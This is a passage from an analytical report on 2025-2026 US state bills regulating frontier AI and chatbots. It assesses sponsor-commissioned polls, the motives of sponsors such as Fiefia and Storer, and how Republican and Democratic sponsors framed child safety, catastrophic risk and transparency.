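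The reported poll questions in Nebraska and Utah are so similar that the same groups may have commissioned both polls, but Storer's remarks don't confirm this. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support for the state's bill.

A sample of 500 is large enough for Storer's purpose. If the pollsters chose voters at random, the margin of error on the 85% figure is about three percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem. The question Storer and Fiefia relied on describes a bill's benefits and, as reported, mentions no drawbacks or objections. It also combines chatbot safety with catastrophic risk. A parent who wants safer chatbots but has never thought about biological weapons would probably say yes, and the poll would count that parent as a supporter of rules on both.

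Such a question also cannot show how much voters care. Utah's House leaders had to choose between passing HB 286 over White House opposition and leaving the issue to Congress, and a poll that tested that choice would have told them more. The question about too much or too little regulation is better because it offers two sides, but in Fiefia's release the phrase "potentially harming children and consumers" appears only on the side that favors regulation. If the pollsters used the same wording, they biased the answers toward regulation.

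A national Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, which AP cites, provides a check because neither group is described as being involved in it. About six in ten Republicans wanted more government involvement in AI, compared with nine in ten Democrats. The Secure AI Project claimed that 91% of Utah Republicans supported HB 286. The two polls asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure bias, but Republican support for regulation appears to be real and considerably weaker than the groups' figure suggests.

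The polls are better evidence of how the sponsors promoted their bills than of why they wrote them. The groups surveyed Utah voters the same month Fiefia unveiled HB 286, too late for the results to have inspired it. Encode then used the results in mass text messages that blamed "an unelected White House bureaucrat" for opposing the bill and urged voters to contact their representatives.

### Fiefia at Google and in the legislature

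Fiefia says he began to distrust technology companies before he entered politics. The son of Tongan immigrants, he grew up in Utah and went to Silicon Valley, where he worked in sales at Google and later managed a team that helped companies use an early Google AI model. He told AP that "Big Tech cares about their bottom line" and that the company was not concerned with "doing right for the human race". He also worked for two software companies, Workday and later Utah-based Domo.

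At Google he saw firsthand how a large company sells AI, though a sales manager would not necessarily have seen its tests for weapons or loss-of-control risks. He also told this story while running for office as a critic of the industry, so it is weaker evidence than his actions before the campaign.

In 2025, his first year in the legislature, Fiefia sponsored the Utah Digital Choice Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, it requires social media services to let users move their data, including their network of contacts, to a competitor. The act challenged the same industry before HB 286 existed, though it did not address catastrophic risk. Advocacy groups were not his only source of ideas, since his other AI bill of 2026, on companion chatbots, drew on recommendations from the state's AI policy office.

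### The 2026 Senate race

Fiefia announced in late 2025 that he would run against Dan McCay, a Republican state senator who had been in the legislature since 2012. McCay said Fiefia had agreed only weeks earlier to endorse him, according to KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*. Fiefia said he had decided to run at the "last second". In his announcement video, quoted in KSL's *This Utah Republican is challenging a longtime GOP lawmaker*, he boasted that he had won "one of the biggest fights Big Tech has ever seen".

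Fiefia was already a candidate when he unveiled HB 286, and a fight with technology companies suited his campaign. AP reported in April that regulating the industry was a centerpiece of that campaign. At a gathering of Republican activists, he raised AI first and joked that people thought it was all he talked about.

McCay opposed the bill. He told AP that it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business", and he was skeptical of "anyone trying to scare society into regulations". But his mailers and billboards mostly promoted his record of cutting taxes.

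Fiefia won nearly 59% of the delegates at the party convention in April, just short of what he needed to eliminate McCay. He won the June 23 primary with 69.5% of the vote (7,038 to 3,088), according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). In November he beat the Democrat Dane Anderson 55% to 45%.

HB 286 was part of the race, but little suggests that it decided the result. In the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), Fiefia said the issues voters raised most were affordability, growth and protecting children online. McCay blamed high prices, anger at incumbents and a bill he had sponsored to subsidize professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), the political scientist Damon Cann mentioned McCay's work on a new state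 flag, Fiefia's popularity and a desire for change. Neither McCay nor Cann attributed the result to HB 286. Two other prominent Republican legislators lost that night, so Fiefia also benefited from a bad year for incumbents.

His victory shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a Republican primary easily. It also makes his motives harder to judge, because the conflict may have helped him as much as it hurt him. His actions after November are better evidence of his motives. He had won his seat and no longer needed a campaign issue, but he still argued in Washington for state AI laws and planned to bring HB 286 back.

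### Storer's record and the evidence on the others

Storer's interest in protecting children online also came before LB1083. In 2025 she sponsored LB383, a bill on the dangers of social media, and she told the committee that conversations with her adult children had led her to look into chatbots "a year or two ago". She gave no similar account of how she became interested in catastrophic risk.

But she used her only priority designation of the year on LB1083 while it still contained the frontier duties, and she proposed a study of the subject after the bill died. She gave up chances to promote other bills by doing so, which is good evidence that she came to care about the frontier half, even if Doris brought it to her.

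Press coverage of the Michigan, Tennessee and Louisiana bills describes no earlier technology bills by Lightner, Zachary, Yager or Miller, so the table is based mostly on how each of them handled the 2025 or 2026 bill.

| Sponsor | Interest before outside groups became involved | Persistence at a cost | Earlier related bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiefia | Clear on technology companies, unclear on catastrophic risk | Strong, though the fight also suited his campaign | Utah Digital Choice Act, 2025 |
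| Storer | Clear on children online, unclear on catastrophic risk | Fairly strong | LB383 on social media, 2025 |
| Lightner | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| Zachary | Unclear | Weak on frontier rules | None reported |
| Yager | Unclear | Weak on frontier rules | None reported |
| Miller | Unclear, with no known outside group | Some at first | None reported |

Lightner introduced her bill before California enacted SB 53 and before Trump's order, so neither event prompted it. Doris testified for it, apparently the next day, so he probably knew about it in advance. The bill's text also follows details of New York's RAISE Act, which had passed the state Senate only 12 days earlier. Someone who followed AI legislation closely very likely helped her, but no published account identifies that person.

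Yager's decision to drop the frontier duties and keep the chatbot rules is consistent with his statement that children were his real concern, but also with wanting a bill that could pass. Zachary made the same cut in the House after telling a committee that catastrophic risk was one of his bill's purposes. He was willing to give up that purpose, though he may have thought he had no choice.

Miller showed some courage in introducing SB 474 while his colleagues were withdrawing AI bills, but he stopped pressing it after three weeks. If he used one of his few non-budget bills in 2027 to revive it, that would be better evidence of his commitment than anything he did in 2026.

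## How Republican and Democratic sponsors described their bills

Several sponsors described their bills as one might expect from their party, with Republicans talking about children and families and Democrats citing scientists and praising their states' AI industries. But two of the five Republican bills, in Michigan and Louisiana, had no child-safety duties, and a Democrat in Illinois sponsored a bill with child protection in its title. When the sponsors spoke and whom they had to persuade seem to explain their language at least as well as party does.

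### One statement from each sponsor

The fairest comparison is between statements that sponsors made while presenting their bills, and two of these are closely comparable. Wiener presented SB 53 on July 16, 2025, shortly after he added the safety-plan duties, at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Storer gave her opening statement on LB1083 to a Nebraska committee about seven months later.

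The other statements are less comparable. The closest equivalent for New York is *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), a statement from May 12, 2025, about six weeks after the RAISE Act's introduction. In it, Gounardes and Bores attacked a plan in Congress to block state AI rules for ten years and offered their bill as a better approach. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's statement on SB 315 comes from a release that the Illinois Senate Democrats issued when the Senate passed the bill. Yager and Zachary's statement comes from their announcement of the Tennessee bill, as reported by the Memphis Flyer.

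Lightner's quotes are about her companion crime bill. The press release for HB 286 on Utah Policy quotes two advocacy groups but not Fiefia, so his entry combines his later remarks in committee and on the House floor. Miller has no known public statement about SB 474, so his entry relies only on the bill's text.

| Sponsor | Occasion | Harm that comes first | Who or what is at fault | Description of the remedy |
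|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener (D) | Committee, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Nobody; risks are "normal" | "transparency" |
| Gounardes and Bores (D) | Statement on Congress, May 2025 | Systems that "fail, discriminate, manipulate" | "unchecked AI deployment" | "Smart, responsible regulations" |
| Edly-Allen (D) | Senate passage, May 2026 | "a preventable catastrophe" | A lack of guardrails | "responsible safeguards" |
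| Lightner (R) | Committee, June 2025, on her crime bill | A phone scam against a grandmother | The criminal who uses AI | "its own penalty" |
| Fiefia (R) | Committee and floor, early 2026 | A teenager's suicide | A company that released its chatbot early | Plans with "no content mandates" |
| Storer (R) | Committee, February 2026 | A teenager's suicide | Chatbots and the companies behind them | Telling the public "what they're already doing" |
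| Yager and Zachary (R) | Announcement, 2026 | "what AI is doing to their kids" | AI chatbots | "basic safety measures" |
| Miller (R) | Bill text, March 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Nobody named | "Frontier AI framework" |

Three of the eight entries put harm to children first, and all three are Republican. If party made no difference, this would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Eight entries are too few to establish a general rule about Republicans and Democrats, especially since one entry is a bill and another concerns a different bill.

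### Harm and blame

Sponsors also changed their emphasis from one statement to the next. Storer began her speech introducing LB1083 with the deaths of teenagers, but her written statement of intent for the bill put public safety before children ("potential risks to public safety and children"). In New York, the sponsors brought up discrimination and manipulation early in their May statement, but less than three months later they put AI-made biological weapons in the headline of *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025). They were responding to a warning from the head of OpenAI, so the news probably determined which harm came first.

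Wiener said that SB 53 was about catastrophic risks and that other bills before the committee dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. He listed weapons first, then major cybercrime and threats to infrastructure. In her warning, Edly-Allen did not describe the catastrophe she wanted to prevent.

The Republicans who talked about children were harsher toward AI companies than any of the Democrats. Fiefia accused a company of rushing out the chatbot that a boy used before he died, and Zachary said that chatbots had contributed to children's deaths. Wiener told the committee that "life is about risk" and joked that a ceiling could fall even on someone hiding in a basement. Edly-Allen compared AI to the "Wild Wild West", blaming missing rules more than any company. The sharpest criticism of developers in her release came from Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy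 group, who objected to "blind trust" in them.

One might expect the opposite from the party that is usually friendlier to business. The difference may come from the choice of harm, because a sponsor who describes a death can point to the company whose product was involved, while a sponsor who warns of a future catastrophe has no one to blame for it yet. Lightner also had a specific wrongdoer in mind, but it was a scammer rather than a technology company.

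Illinois Democrats were not all hostile to the industry either. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes a bill that OpenAI initiated and Senator Bill Cunningham, the Democratic chair, presented in April. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they followed European safety rules or reached an agreement with a federal agency and published what they were required to do.

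### Innovation, Washington and experts

| Sponsor | Innovation | Washington | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener (D) | San Francisco is "the beating heart of AI innovation" | Congress is doing "literally nothing" | The governor's working group |
| Gounardes and Bores (D) | "a thriving AI industry" | Congress risks "a 10-year regulatory vacuum" | "scientists, engineers, and international bodies" |
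| Edly-Allen (D) | "not about stopping innovation" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Lightner (R) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Fiefia (R) | The bill "doesn't touch development" | None reported from these remarks | None reported from these remarks |
| Storer (R) | No effect on Nebraska start-ups | The bill fits Trump's order | "the people building something" |
| Yager and Zachary (R) | None reported | Voters want the state to act first | AI companies' warnings about weapons, in the press release |
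| Miller (R) | None in the bill | The state may pass reports to federal agencies | Outside specialists help assess risks |

All the Democratic sponsors presented their bills as good for AI or at least compatible with its growth. Wiener talked about curing diseases and tackling climate change before he mentioned any dangers. Edly-Allen similarly spoke of AI's "extraordinary promises" when Pritzker signed SB 315 (Illinois Senate Democrats, 2026).

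Fiefia and Storer said little about what AI might achieve and instead offered reassurance about what the government would not do, such as approve products or tell companies how to build them. Their approach and Wiener's both address the complaint that regulation would hurt the industry. A Republican audience would probably care more about limits on government, while Wiener had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed his previous bill partly because of how it treated large models. Wiener told the committee that he needed to "make sure that the Administration is going to be on board".

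That also helps explain why Wiener relied so heavily on experts. SB 53 drew on the work of Newsom's own working group, so citing the group reminded the governor that he had asked for the advice. Wiener pointed out that its members included one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047. In The American Bazaar, he urged lawmakers to work with "our top AI minds". His office then collected endorsements from researchers and business founders. Its *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that sandwich shops faced more legal requirements than AI companies.

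Sponsors from both parties cited expert warnings. The first sentence of Storer's statement of intent cites "statements from AI companies and independent experts". Gounardes and Bores used similar evidence when they quoted Altman. Edly-Allen, a Democrat, cited no expert in her statement on SB 315. Wiener gave experts more attention than Storer did, but both treated expert warnings as a reason to act.

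The sponsors' views of Washington divided more clearly by party. Gounardes and Bores called the proposed federal ban on state rules "abdication". Wiener complained about Congress while answering Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic colleague who wanted him to settle his differences with the bill's opponents. In the same reply, he accused Congress of having tried to stop states from protecting children from sexual deepfakes. So he did use child safety as an argument, but for state authority rather than for SB 53's own provisions.

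Yager and Zachary criticized federal delay more gently. In their announcement, they cited an Anchor Research poll of 503 people in which 67% wanted Tennessee to act without waiting for Congress. Republican sponsors had a reason to avoid attacking a president of their own party, while Democrats risked little politically by criticizing a Republican Congress.

### Shared words for the remedy

Wiener told his committee that SB 53 was "not about liability, it's about transparency". Fiefia and Storer also described their bills as disclosure rules, so the word "transparency" does not identify a sponsor's party. The California State Assembly committee that analyzed SB 53 used "light touch" to describe Wiener's bill, so that phrase doesn't identify a party either, though it sounds Republican.

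Sponsors from both parties also appealed to common sense. Zachary called the Tennessee bill "common sense". Wiener praised "commonsense guardrails" in the California Governor's Office announcement of SB 53's signing, and Gounardes and Bores (2025) defended "commonsense AI safeguards" in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear*. Sponsors can use the phrase to suggest that reasonable people already agree, without explaining what the bill requires.

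Sponsors in both parties also argued that their bills would make companies keep promises they had already made. Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments into law so that every company competed on equal terms. Storer and the release for Fiefia's bill made nearly the same point. The argument is useful in either party because it makes a new legal duty sound inexpensive.

### Titles and legislative findings

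A bill's title is better evidence than a quotation in one respect, because the sponsor or drafter chose it and no reporter selected it.

| Bill | Year | Sponsor's party | Title | Child-safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 2025 | D | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | D | Responsible AI Safety and Education Act | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | 2025 | R | Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act | No |
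| Utah HB 286 | 2026 | R | Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act | Yes |
| Nebraska LB1083 | 2026 | R | Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act | Yes |
| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | 2026 | R | Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act | Yes |
| Louisiana SB 474 | 2026 | R | Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act | No |
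| Illinois SB 3261 | 2026 | D | Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3312 | 2026 | D | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No |

Only two of the nine titles mention children, and a Republican bill and a Democratic bill share that same title. Six titles contain the word "transparency". The title of Storer's bill, LB1083, does not indicate that it concerns chatbots or minors, although she began her speech with those subjects.

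Miller's title is the only one that focuses on local industry. The original text of Louisiana's SB 474 would also have required companies to guard unreleased models against "state-sponsored or other sophisticated threat actors". This national security language suits a Republican bill without any appeal to families.

Some bills contain findings, in which the legislature explains why it is acting. Illinois SB 3261 has 13. The first covers AI's benefits in medicine, agriculture and climate science, and the eighth covers the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. None of the findings mentions children, though the bill's title does and the bill would require child-protection plans from large chatbot providers.

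The most likely explanation is that someone added child safety to an existing frontier bill without changing the bill's stated reasons. Michigan's and Louisiana's bills go straight from their titles to definitions, so they have no findings to compare.

### A Democratic bill on children and catastrophe

Edly-Allen, the Democrat who later sponsored SB 315, filed SB 3261 on February 3, 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), six Democrats joined as cosponsors on February 26, and Republican Sue Rezin joined the next day. Rezin was later also the first Republican to cosponsor SB 315. Representative Daniel Didech, another Democrat, sponsored a House bill with the same title, HB 4705, according to the website of the radio station Cities 92.9.

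Democrats wrote combined bills at the same time as Republicans in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee did. The Illinois bill had the same title as Tennessee's but was more demanding. It included third-party audits and would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

Edly-Allen offered legislators a second option, SB 3312, which dealt only with catastrophic risk. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* also proposed a public computing cluster, as California had in SB 53. Cutinello reports that she presented both bills at the April hearing. SB 315, the law that eventually passed, kept the focus on catastrophe and included audits like those in SB 3261. Edly-Allen, the Democratic sponsor, had used both approaches before settling on one, so her statement on SB 315 understates how far she had embraced child safety.

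Rezin sounded more like the Republican sponsors in other states. At the hearing she described "an explosion in AI companions and AI friends without guardrails" and said her chatbot bill was meant to protect children. It would have made companies liable for certain harms, which goes further than requiring disclosure. But Laura Ellman, a Democrat, presented a bill that same day against chatbots that encourage suicide, so concern about chatbots crossed party lines in Illinois.

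When the package passed the Senate, the Illinois Senate GOP's *AI Transparency* (2026) described the bills as ways to increase "transparency, accountability, and consumer protections". Edly-Allen could have described them in almost the same way. The list of subjects in *AI Transparency* began with AI safety standards rather than children, and AI companions came near the end.

### Surveys of legislators by party

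Surveys can show whether these few sponsors resemble other members of their parties, though the best one predates ChatGPT. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

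About two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference by party. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. The sample included only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

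Republicans and Democrats in the sample disagreed about the remedy. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. The gap between the parties on formal regulation is statistically significant, and it helps explain why a Republican sponsor would emphasize plans that companies write themselves. The parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which only 45% of the whole sample supported.

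Republicans also ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice. But the parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on specific policy questions, so Wiener's reliance on researchers would not necessarily have put Republicans off.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022, which show how wording can affect votes. Greg Chaney, a Republican in Idaho, sponsored a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. His supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. Chaney then stressed the need to "see inside the black box" and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The heavily Republican legislature passed the amended bill unanimously. Two years later, a Colorado bill on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

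The researchers use the term "subsystem shopping" for a common tactic, attaching a new issue to an established policy area where supporters can find allies. Their cases end before the frontier bills, but linking catastrophic risk to child safety fits the description well, as does Miller's choice of infrastructure. Sponsors who used these links could expect help from people who had never worked on AI.

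Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous March 2026 survey of 40 Ohio legislators, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor state regulation of AI. Among Republicans, 40% wanted states to regulate AI, 28% preferred the federal government, 24% were undecided and 8% opposed any regulation. Among Democrats, 73% preferred federal regulation and 7% preferred state regulation.

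The percentages fit 25 Republicans and 15 Democrats, in which case the 7% was one Democrat. The Democrats may also have distrusted a Republican-controlled state legislature. Still, many Republicans in that small group supported state regulation three months after Trump's order, so Fiefia's defense of state power was probably not unusual among Republican legislators.

Other officials are more sharply divided by party. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found Republicans consistently less supportive of regulation across surveys from 2022 and 2023. In Congress, NOTUS found in 2026 that most Democrats wanted more guardrails and most Republicans preferred a hands-off approach. Neither source covers state legislators, but both suggest that the Republican sponsors of frontier bills were more willing to regulate than much of their party.

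### Other explanations for the difference

A bill's year is a better guide to whether it covered child safety than its sponsor's party. None of the three bills from 2025 covered it, including Lightner's, but sponsors from both parties added it in 2026. They had more cases to cite by then. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Illinois hearing that at least seven families had sued AI companies after their children's suicides. By June, Fortune (2026) reported that states were examining both how chatbots treat children and how developers prevent catastrophes. The year does not explain Miller's bill or SB 315, which are also from 2026 but have no child-safety duties.

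The executive order's exception for child-safety laws gave Republican sponsors another reason to mention children, and Storer cited it openly. Illinois Democrats could have seen an advantage in it too, since the order also threatened their laws. But they dropped child safety from the frontier bill they passed, and Miller never included it. The exception probably encouraged some sponsors but didn't determine what any of them wrote.

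A large local AI industry would give a sponsor more reason to praise innovation. According to the California Governor's Office, 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024 were in California, compared with 5.8% in New York. California also had 32 of the top 50 AI companies. The industry's size explains much of Wiener's language, because he represents San Francisco. It explains less in Illinois, where Edly-Allen made similar promises about innovation with fewer developers to reassure.

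Shared drafting help may explain much of what the sponsors had in common, including their arguments. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which worked on the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills, had both been official sponsors of SB 53. In Illinois, Wisor listed children's suicides first among the harms, then biological weapons and cyberattacks. Storer had covered the same subjects in Nebraska two months earlier, also starting with suicide.

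The Secure AI Project's emphasis had changed since the previous summer. In Michigan, according to MIRS and The Gander, its representative had talked about hacking and biological weapons, and neither outlet reported him mentioning children. He was speaking in support of a Republican's bill, so the group had not used the catastrophe argument only with Democrats. Its later attention to children may reflect new lawsuits, the executive order or what had persuaded legislators elsewhere. Whatever the reason, some of the language that sounds like a party's own probably came from advisers who worked with both parties.
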